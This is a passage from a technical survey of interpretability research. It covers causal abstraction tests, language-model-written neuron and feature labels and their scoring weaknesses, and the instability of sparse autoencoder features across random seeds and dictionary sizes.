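A rotation is a simple map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a simple one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that:

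- the possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do;
- no two inputs produce the same activation in any layer;
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network's neurons can be divided up to match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem concerns swaps whose values come from real inputs, as is usual in practice. It depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and look up the value that any algorithm would give its variable. Whatever output the algorithm predicts after the swap, some activation produces it, and the map can be built so that the swap results in that activation. In the addition example, S, T, U and the scheme based on the largest number would all pass.

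These conditions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers, the design behind current language models, when their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact. They accept that the third can fail in theory but think it usually holds in practice.

Their experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. On the task of comparing pairs, a flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% for a network with random weights. The experiments also used Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification, a task with a well-known published circuit. One example is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's only variable recorded the order in which the names appear. The alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of every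 size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only at about training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect results at every step, including before training.

An untrained model has not learned to use the order of names, so the map must have supplied the skill that the test attributed to the model. But the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% even with a flexible map, and further experiments suggested that the map was too small. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so training may not find it.

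Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. But if the researcher allows any map, almost every hypothesis can pass the test.

### Several explanations for the same network

Problems also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained no map. They used networks small enough for a program to search exhaustively for explanations, and counted those that passed the usual tests.

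Méloux and colleagues' main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a". Both give the same output for every input but use different intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and explained it in two ways.

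In one search, they began with two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's variables. They found 159 ways to assign the variables to neurons with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. In the other search, they began with circuits. They found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and counted the consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. There were 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

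Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

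These totals overstate the problem, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A network with spare neurons might contain two copies. The more worrying result is that both algorithms they tried passed. A researcher who had thought of only one would have taken its perfect score as confirmation.

Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in their experiments. They also consider whether an explanation has to be unique, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that lets them do so. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. Accepting any explanation that works is reasonable for an engineer, but it means giving up the claim that its variables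 are the network's own.

### Making the test harder to pass

The natural reply to Sutter's theorem is to restrict the map, for example to linear functions. In the same experiments, linear maps did not always fit well, and on the pair-comparison task their IIA fell substantially by the third layer. With the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and its score roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. Because untrained models fail the linear test, passing it is some evidence about a trained model.

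The restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, but there is evidence that they store some in other ways. This is a clear case of the theory-ladenness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. Linear maps can also contribute to IIA themselves. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found an IIA above the model's own accuracy. Geiger and colleagues had found that DAS could not raise IIA in small untrained networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A linear map also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, since Méloux's networks had many explanations even without a learned map.

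Researchers can also test whether the map works on new inputs. The map in Sutter's proof amounts to an extreme form of overfitting, so it may fail on inputs outside the training data. Sutter and colleagues' maps generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another. A held-out test is therefore useful only if the new inputs differ from the training data in a way that a memorised map couldn't handle.

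Muratore and Mathis (2026) give a good example of a demanding test in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. Citing Sutter's result, they used linear maps to find where a small version of Gemma represents the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They then changed the option labels without retraining the map. With lowercase letters, every swap worked. When only the source question had digit labels, 92% to 96% of swaps worked. When only the base question had them, fewer than half worked, although the model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The map captures something that carries over from one set of labels to another, but the model evidently doesn't rely on it alone to answer digit-labelled questions. A single IIA score on the original labels would not have shown this.

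### Searching for the variables as well

Harder tests can reject a bad hypothesis but don't supply a better one. Several recent projects try to reduce how much the researcher has to propose.

Muratore and Mathis observe that IIA uses only the answer that the algorithm gives after a swap, not its internal steps. They therefore ask the researcher for a list of possible answers and a rule for what a swap should do. For multiple-choice questions, the list is the four labels, and the rule is that the answer to the base question should take the position of the source question's answer. The program reads everything else from the model's probabilities.

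This lets researchers study tasks for which nobody can write a short algorithm, such as answering science questions. After a swap, Gemma gave the answer for the source's position in 94.8% of cases. When the model had got the source question wrong, the swap reproduced its wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a map trained on the correct answers. The method therefore follows the model's actual computation more closely than that map does. On a standard set of tasks, it performed about as well as DAS when both had the same data and training time.

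But a person still decides that "position of the correct option" is the variable and lists its values. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that this may be difficult for abstract variables. Even listing the values for the carry in two-digit addition requires working out the two possible sums, which is the task itself.

A language model can propose the hypothesis instead. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the agent must test its hypothesis in an experiment with at least one causal intervention. This guards against explanations that merely sound right, but the variables are limited to those the language model suggests.

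Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, go furthest, because their program learns the variables from the activations without anyone proposing them. It assumes that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor summarises some earlier neurons and helps determine the values of some later ones. The program learns these connections by predicting the activations.

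Many sets of factors could fit the same data, so to choose among them, the method assumes that each factor has at least one neuron that feeds into it and no other factor, and at least one neuron that it alone controls. Saulus and colleagues call these neurons anchors. They prove that, if anchors exist, the pattern of connections between neurons and factors is unique except for the numbering of the factors. If each factor is also a weighted sum of its input neurons, its values are fixed except for their scale and starting point. This provides the kind of uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found missing, but it depends on an assumption that may not hold in a real network.

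The program was tested on five small networks that had learned to tell whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3. The program received the activations of 96 neurons and instructions to find three factors. The factors matched the concepts a person would use with an average score of 0.72, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant concepts such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2.

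Divisibility by 3 matched much less closely, at 0.32. Saulus and colleagues suggest that the networks may use a different strategy, perhaps a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. Their experiment can't settle this, and they have not yet tested whether changing a factor changes the output as expected. They also had to tell the program how many factors to look for.

The program returns each factor as an unnamed set of connections and weights. Saulus and colleagues could recognise divisibility by 2 because it was on the list of concepts they compared the factors against. A factor that stood for an unfamiliar shortcut and a factor that stood for nothing would both score poorly against every concept on the list.

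## Neuron and feature labels written by language models

A unit that matches nothing on a researcher's list may still have a description in ordinary English. Language models can write such descriptions, called labels, without a predefined list of candidates. The vocabulary is still limited, because a label has to be short, fit the few dozen passages that the explainer reads, and be something the scorer can apply.

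### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that most later systems adapt. Working at OpenAI, they had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps:

1. Run GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and record the neuron's activation at each token (a word or part of a word).
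2. Show GPT-4 the 20 texts that activate the neuron most, along with the activations, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give another instance of GPT-4, the simulator, this explanation and some texts without activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated. Scale doesn't matter, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for real values of 10, 20 and 30 score 1. Most neurons rarely activate, so a random sample of texts would contain few activations to compare with the predictions. The usual scoring set therefore combines five texts that activate the neuron strongly with five random ones.

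A label can predict a neuron's activations without capturing how they affect the model's output. Bills and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 ran, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the neuron held at its average)

A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. Because this test was resource-intensive, the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

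Most scores were low. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, well under 1% of the total, and described most of these as not very interesting. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. The researchers then looked for directions in that layer instead of neurons, and these averaged 0.718. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions, and repeated. The resulting directions suit the explainer's vocabulary but may play no particular role in GPT-2's computation.

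OpenAI suggested that a short label might fail because a neuron responds to many unrelated things, or because it represents "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". Such concepts would belong to Been Kim's M minus H. GPT-4 may also have missed some patterns, since its labels were worse than human-written ones.

High scores were unreliable too. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023). They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each label, and searched a large collection of text for other words that activated each neuron. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about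 Wednesday but not to one about Thursday. When Huang and colleagues swapped activations between inputs, they found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels implied.

They explain the high scores with the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the chance of detecting the error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so a label that is half wrong would almost always get a perfect score.

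Some of the trouble comes from the ambiguity of English. Huang and colleagues point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Researchers could define a stricter form of English for labels, but people would need training to read it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might then be a better choice.

### Sorting passages instead of predicting numbers

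In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues developed less compute-intensive tests for sparse autoencoder features and released them in a software library called Delphi. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Delphi and OpenAI's simulation method dominate current practice.

A typical feature is inactive on almost all text, so Paulo and colleagues test whether a language model, the scorer, can use a label to tell activating passages from the rest. Their two main tests are detection, which uses whole passages, and fuzzing, which uses passages with marked tokens. The scorer judges five passages at a time, and in fuzzing it should accept a passage only if every marked token fits the label. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, fuzzing cost about $680 per 100,000 features, compared with $18,700 for token-by-token simulation.

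The lower cost makes it practical to test labels on weaker examples as well as the strongest ones. One of their features responded to "buffer" and related words. The explainer wrote a narrow label about things that separate or protect when given only the strongest examples, and a broader one that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television series *Buffy* when given examples of all strengths. The counts below are made up to show how detection separates two such labels.

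| Passages | Number | Narrow label correct | Broad label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating, such as "a buffer between the two armies" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weakly activating, such as "a buffer solution" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weakly activating, such as "film buffs" | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Not activating, on random subjects | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With only the strongest and the non-activating passages, both labels score 30 out of 30. With all 40 passages, the narrow label scores 32 (80%) and the broad label scores 40 (100%). In the actual experiment, the narrow label scored 74% on detection and 80% on fuzzing, while the broad label scored 93% and 95%.

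A third label, "words that begin with *buff*", would also score 40 out of 40. A passage about buffaloes or buffets could show it was wrong, but random passages rarely mention either. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest drawing counterexamples from similar features, much as McCann proposes.

Including weaker examples doesn't always improve a label. For a feature that responded to descriptions of food, a label written from the strongest examples scored 89% on both detection and fuzzing. When the examples covered all strengths, the label was a vague one about tokens near prepositions and articles, and it scored 54% on detection and 57% on fuzzing, compared with 50% for guessing.

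The same label can also score well on one test and poorly on another. A label describing verbs that link a subject to further information scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection, because it identified the right words but not the contexts in which they activated the feature. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise a marked address but couldn't predict which parts of it would activate the feature.

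### Features defined by their effect on output

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all ask what activates a unit. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with no simple pattern in its inputs that made Gemma-2-9b produce words associated with reputation. Their intervention score is designed for such cases. They change the feature's activation while the model writes, then ask how much more likely the scorer finds the label after reading the result:

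S = average of [log p(label | text written with the change) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

If the scorer gives the label a probability of 4% after the changed text and 1% after ordinary text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39. A strong enough change could make the model repeat one word endlessly, which would be easy to label, so the researchers compare only changes that shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. Features with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to have higher intervention scores. Some features that seem meaningless may therefore just be easier to describe by what they do.

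Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used effects on output to write the labels too. One of their methods takes the feature's direction, v, and computes

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns its last activation into a score for every possible next token. The highest values in w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most. The explainer reads the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values and writes a label. Another method amplifies the feature while the model runs and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

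In one example, the inputs that activated a feature suggested it was about bidding and competition, while the tokens it promoted were "war" and its equivalents in other languages. Together, they suggest something that a label based on either alone would have missed, which is that the feature helps produce "war" in phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more on average. For the output test, a judge had to pick out the texts written with that feature amplified from three sets, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the pass rates for one group of features in Gemma-2 2B:

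| Evidence given to the explainer | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature most | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Tokens that its direction promotes | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Tokens whose scores change when it is amplified | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three | 66.6% | 64.9% |

*SAEExplainer* has since adopted the same pair of tests.

Labels based on output can also reveal gaps in the probe dataset. Some features look "dead" because no text in the dataset activates them, so an ordinary explainer has no examples to work from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from these features' output labels and promoted tokens. The prompts activated 62% of those taken from the model's running internal state, but only 9% of those taken from the output of a single component within a layer.

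However, this approach replaces one restriction on vocabulary with another. The evidence now consists of the subject model's own tokens, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge may not suit a feature that tracks, for example, a position in the text.

### An audit of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who took part in the SPAR research programme in autumn 2025, checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features in one layer of Gemma-2 2B. They required a label to cover most of the feature's activations, allow for edge cases, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect on output, and take no more than two brief sentences. Nineteen labels failed:

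- Seven were too narrow or too broad.
- Seven described inputs when the feature seemed to be about output.
- Three were unclear or too long, including one that spent 89 words listing days and times.
- Two were wrong. One of these said "short substrings" for a feature that responded to tokens ending in "u".

They then compared Delphi's labels with ones that expert researchers had written to meet the criteria. On 27 features, the experts' labels averaged 58% on detection and Delphi's averaged 85%. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. For another, the expert wrote that the feature anticipated a next token related to applications, and that label scored 55%. Delphi's label, which described the inputs, scored 85.5%.

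Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer has trouble applying labels with qualifications. If so, choosing labels by score favours labels a language model can apply easily, even when they are less accurate. An agent that ran its own experiments drifted towards Delphi's style of label for this reason. But the auditors set the criteria themselves, and their only scorer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger one might handle qualifications better. The auditors also suggest that many features may be too muddled for any single sentence to describe well.

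*NeuronScope* (2026) allows a neuron to have several labels instead of requiring a single description. Its software splits a draft explanation into separate conditions, each of which a test could refute, and groups related conditions. Each group has its own label.

### High scores without the explanation

A score is meant to measure how much a label helps predict behaviour, but a scorer may be able to predict the behaviour without the label. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this with text classifiers instead of neurons. Language models had to predict a classifier's answers on test texts, half of which the classifier had got wrong. A language model that classified every text correctly would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time.

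Simulators that saw only the task description and class names matched the model's answers more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Correct answers could account for at most 50 percentage points of that agreement, so the simulators must also have reproduced at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Giving them explanations added little. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both methods had the same average score of 0.712.

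Poché and colleagues hid the class names, which should have forced the simulator to use the explanations. The best "explanation" merely named the predicted class, which helped because it revealed which hidden name was which. Explanations still helped in other cases, mostly with emotions that are hard to tell apart, where the simulator's own knowledge was less useful.

Neuron labels should be less vulnerable to this problem, because a scorer can't know from general knowledge what a neuron responds to. However, the test passages can reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. Most of the activating passages were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave 97.9% accuracy, averaged over activating and non-activating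 passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in non-activating passages were placed at random instead, the rule would reach 88.0%, which is not clearly better than the models. A rule that only counted the marks reached 96.9%, regardless of their positions.

OpenAI's simulation data have a similar flaw. The files list each neuron's five most activating texts first. On 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five texts gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, which did not see the order.

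These rules show that a high score is possible without the label, but not that the scoring models ignored it. In the few fuzzing passages where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed the rule. It is unclear whether they used the number of marks.

Chen also found good evidence that simulators can use labels. On passages cut at random points, so that position provided no clue, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers, averaged 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Shuffling the labels is an easy check, and Chen recommends also reporting the score of the best rule that ignores them.

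### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Even a scorer that uses the label properly may give a high score to a feature that reflects nothing the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and graded the labels by fuzzing. Labels for the random copies often scored about as well as those for the trained models, particularly at the larger sizes.

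Heap and colleagues also ran a trained model in which every token received a new random input vector each time it appeared. Its features scored close to chance, so the scorer was not giving every label a high score.

The labels for the random copies may well have been true. Even a random network turns the same token into related activations each time, so a feature can respond reliably to a single word, and a label that names the word is accurate. To measure how concentrated a feature is, Heap and colleagues used entropy:

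H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. With base-2 logarithms, a feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models, which suggests that features in later layers are more abstract. In the random copies, entropy was generally lower and did not show the same rise.

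Paulo and colleagues had reported a seemingly more reassuring result from a control in which they randomised the autoencoder but left the language model intact. The median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with about 0.76 for ordinary features. The lower score shows that training the autoencoder matters, but it is compatible with Heap's finding that an autoencoder can find easily labelled features in an untrained network.

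### Judging features without labels

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, question the assumption that every meaningful feature can be described briefly. In their main test, a person or a language model sees five passages and tries to find the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature at all. The other four activate it to a similar degree. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

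Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model and averaged 65%. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. They also tried a method that needs much less computation, which checks whether activating passages have similar numerical representations in a small text model, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48.

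A label that gives only a topic also misses differences between passages that activate a feature strongly and passages that activate it weakly. In a variation on the task, all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder did so more strongly or more weakly than the other four. When the four came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the intruder 51% of the time. If features were simply on or off and each had one meaning, it should have done no better than the 20% expected by chance.

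Intruder detection removes English from the test but still depends on what people can recognise. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively, and they regard it as good news that language models did not seem to find patterns people missed. For someone looking for concepts in M minus H, the most interesting result would be a feature for which models could spot the intruder and people couldn't. The test also doesn't solve the problem Heap and colleagues found, since the intruder should be easy to spot when a feature in a random network responds to one word.

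### True labels and shared ones

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's pattern-matching instead of a good description. In the original method, GPT-4 both wrote and graded the labels, as Llama does in DECODE. For example, an explainer might give the label "formal tone" to a feature that tracks legal deadlines. The label will score well if the scorer associates formal tone with the same passages.

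Bills and colleagues considered whether explanations might help the simulator in ways that people couldn't understand. They found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, which makes this unlikely, though a plausible label could still mislead both people and models.

Paulo and Belrose's results hint that models share habits of judgement. In the intruder task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with Llama 3.1 70B's and 0.84 with the human scores. Llama's correlation with the human scores was 0.77. But the people answered 10 to 20 questions per feature and the models answered 100, so noise in the human scores could explain why the models' scores correlated more with each other than with the human scores.

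Tests that run new sentences through the subject model provide stronger evidence. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, the feature itself has to respond to the sentences, so agreement between the explainer and the model that writes them is not enough. Bills and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to detect "stop" but actually responded to "don't stop" and "won't stop". Such a test could catch this mistake, because most new sentences containing "stop" would not activate the neuron.

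A label that is only roughly right can still pass the input test, because the fitting sentences only have to activate the feature more than the neutral ones do. When English has no exact phrase for a feature, the nearest one may therefore pass. Huang and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they also looked for activating words that the label failed to cover. But they relied on GPT-3.5 to decide whether each word fitted the label, so a language model's understanding of English still affected the result.

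## Sparse autoencoder features found without labels

A sparse autoencoder first determines which directions will receive labels, and a language model then writes the labels. The autoencoder's features depend on choices that people make before training and, to some extent, on chance. Many researchers had hoped that the features would be the subject model's own vocabulary, because the autoencoder works without a list of concepts.

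### How an autoencoder learns its features

An autoencoder converts an activation x into a list f with one number for each feature, then rebuilds x from f. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_enc and b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in f is that feature's strength. The function σ turns most of the numbers in f into zeros. Training minimises

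‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on activity in f, such as the sum of its entries, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

No concept appears in these equations, but researchers have to settle four things:

- The encoder function σ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. JumpReLU also removes positive numbers below a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
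- The number of features. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2 small.
- The sparsity, which depends on λ or k.
- The training text.

The training text affects which features an autoencoder finds. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, list features from autoencoders trained on different collections of text. News headlines produced features for cats, the film industry and "how to" questions. Speeches in the US Congress produced features for the national debt, postal reform and North Dakota.

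### The geometry that each encoder assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of σ determines which concepts a single feature can represent. A ReLU feature is active wherever w · x + b > 0, where w is its row of the encoder matrix and b is its constant. This region is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

Suppose a network places cold, mild and hot weather at 1, 2 and 3 along a line. A feature with its boundary at 1.5 can be active for mild and hot weather, and one with its boundary at 2.5 for cold and mild weather. No ReLU feature can be active for mild weather alone. JumpReLU has the same limitation, because its threshold only moves the boundary.

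In a TopK autoencoder, a feature's activation must also be among the k largest, so the region where the feature is active can have a more flexible shape. But TopK allows the same number of active features for every input. This suits a network whose concepts all have the same dimension, meaning their examples vary in the same number of independent ways. There is evidence, though, that language models represent truth along one direction and the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions.

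Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data, where they knew the concepts because they had created them as clusters of points. They measured how well a feature matched a cluster with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activating points that belong to the cluster, and recall is the share of the cluster's points that activate the feature. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never above 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate.

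A second experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the 6-dimensional cluster, k = 8 was enough. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted better because they can vary how many features they use for each input.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder, SpaDE, that measures an activation's distance from a set of learned reference points. It scored 1 on both of the two-dimensional clusters, as expected, since they built SpaDE for the properties they put into the data. It also did better than the other encoders on activations from an image model, where it had a perfect feature for several classes, including French horns and petrol pumps. But SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can split a concept too finely. The image test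 measured success against ten human categories, so it could not show whether SpaDE finds more of the concepts that people lack.

Several features together may represent a concept that no single feature does. In the weather example, only mild weather activates both of the features described above. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a finite set of data points, some group of ReLU features can isolate a concept if and only if no other point lies inside the concept's convex hull. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the concept's examples. A ring of points around another cluster fails this condition, so no number of ReLU features can isolate the ring.

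Zhang and colleagues also tested a cluster surrounded by others. The best single ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.405, while a combination of seven reached 0.887. A program that labels features one at a time would miss a concept like this, even though the autoencoder preserved the information.

### Changing the random seed

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which are determined by a seed. If an autoencoder recovered a network's true features, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two TopK autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order.

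Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of the features were shared. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder had no match in the other eight.

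Some of the unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. Its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder had a vague label about characters inside longer words. Shared features had better labels on average, but anyone who trained only one autoencoder would have missed some intelligible features.

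The number of features that reappear when the seed changes depends on the choices listed earlier. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier work had found that small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that disappear between runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never.

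The unstable features mostly tracked superficial details such as fragments of words. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels and 11.3% of the labels for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Removing unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But both measures are averages over ordinary text, so removing a feature that matters only in rare situations would barely change them.

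Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. This is possible because two autoencoders can cover the same region with different sets of directions. For example, a direction equally close to three perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each. It fails the 0.7 test against all three, but it lies entirely within the region they span.

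For these features, the seed determines which directions are named. A claim about one feature probably won't hold for the next run, though a claim about the region as a whole may. Good reconstruction does not prevent this, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

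Leask and colleagues examined the related hope that a large enough dictionary would contain a "canonical" set of features, one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They first compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2 small. In the larger one, 657 features, including one that responded to "make sure", had no close match in the smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information, not just representing the same information more coarsely.

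The penalty on activity also encourages the autoencoder to merge concepts, so a larger dictionary isn't simply more complete. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would use two of them for a blue square. A dictionary of nine could have a separate feature for every combination and use only one.

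Training favours the nine combined features because they incur a smaller penalty. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the feature activations. Two separate features with an activation of 1 each incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between them, reproduces their sum with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. This is true even if the network treats colour and shape as entirely separate.

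To look for features in GPT-2 that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 features in a large dictionary. It rewrote each direction as a mixture of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. The Albert Einstein feature became a mixture that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's components, GPT-4o mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

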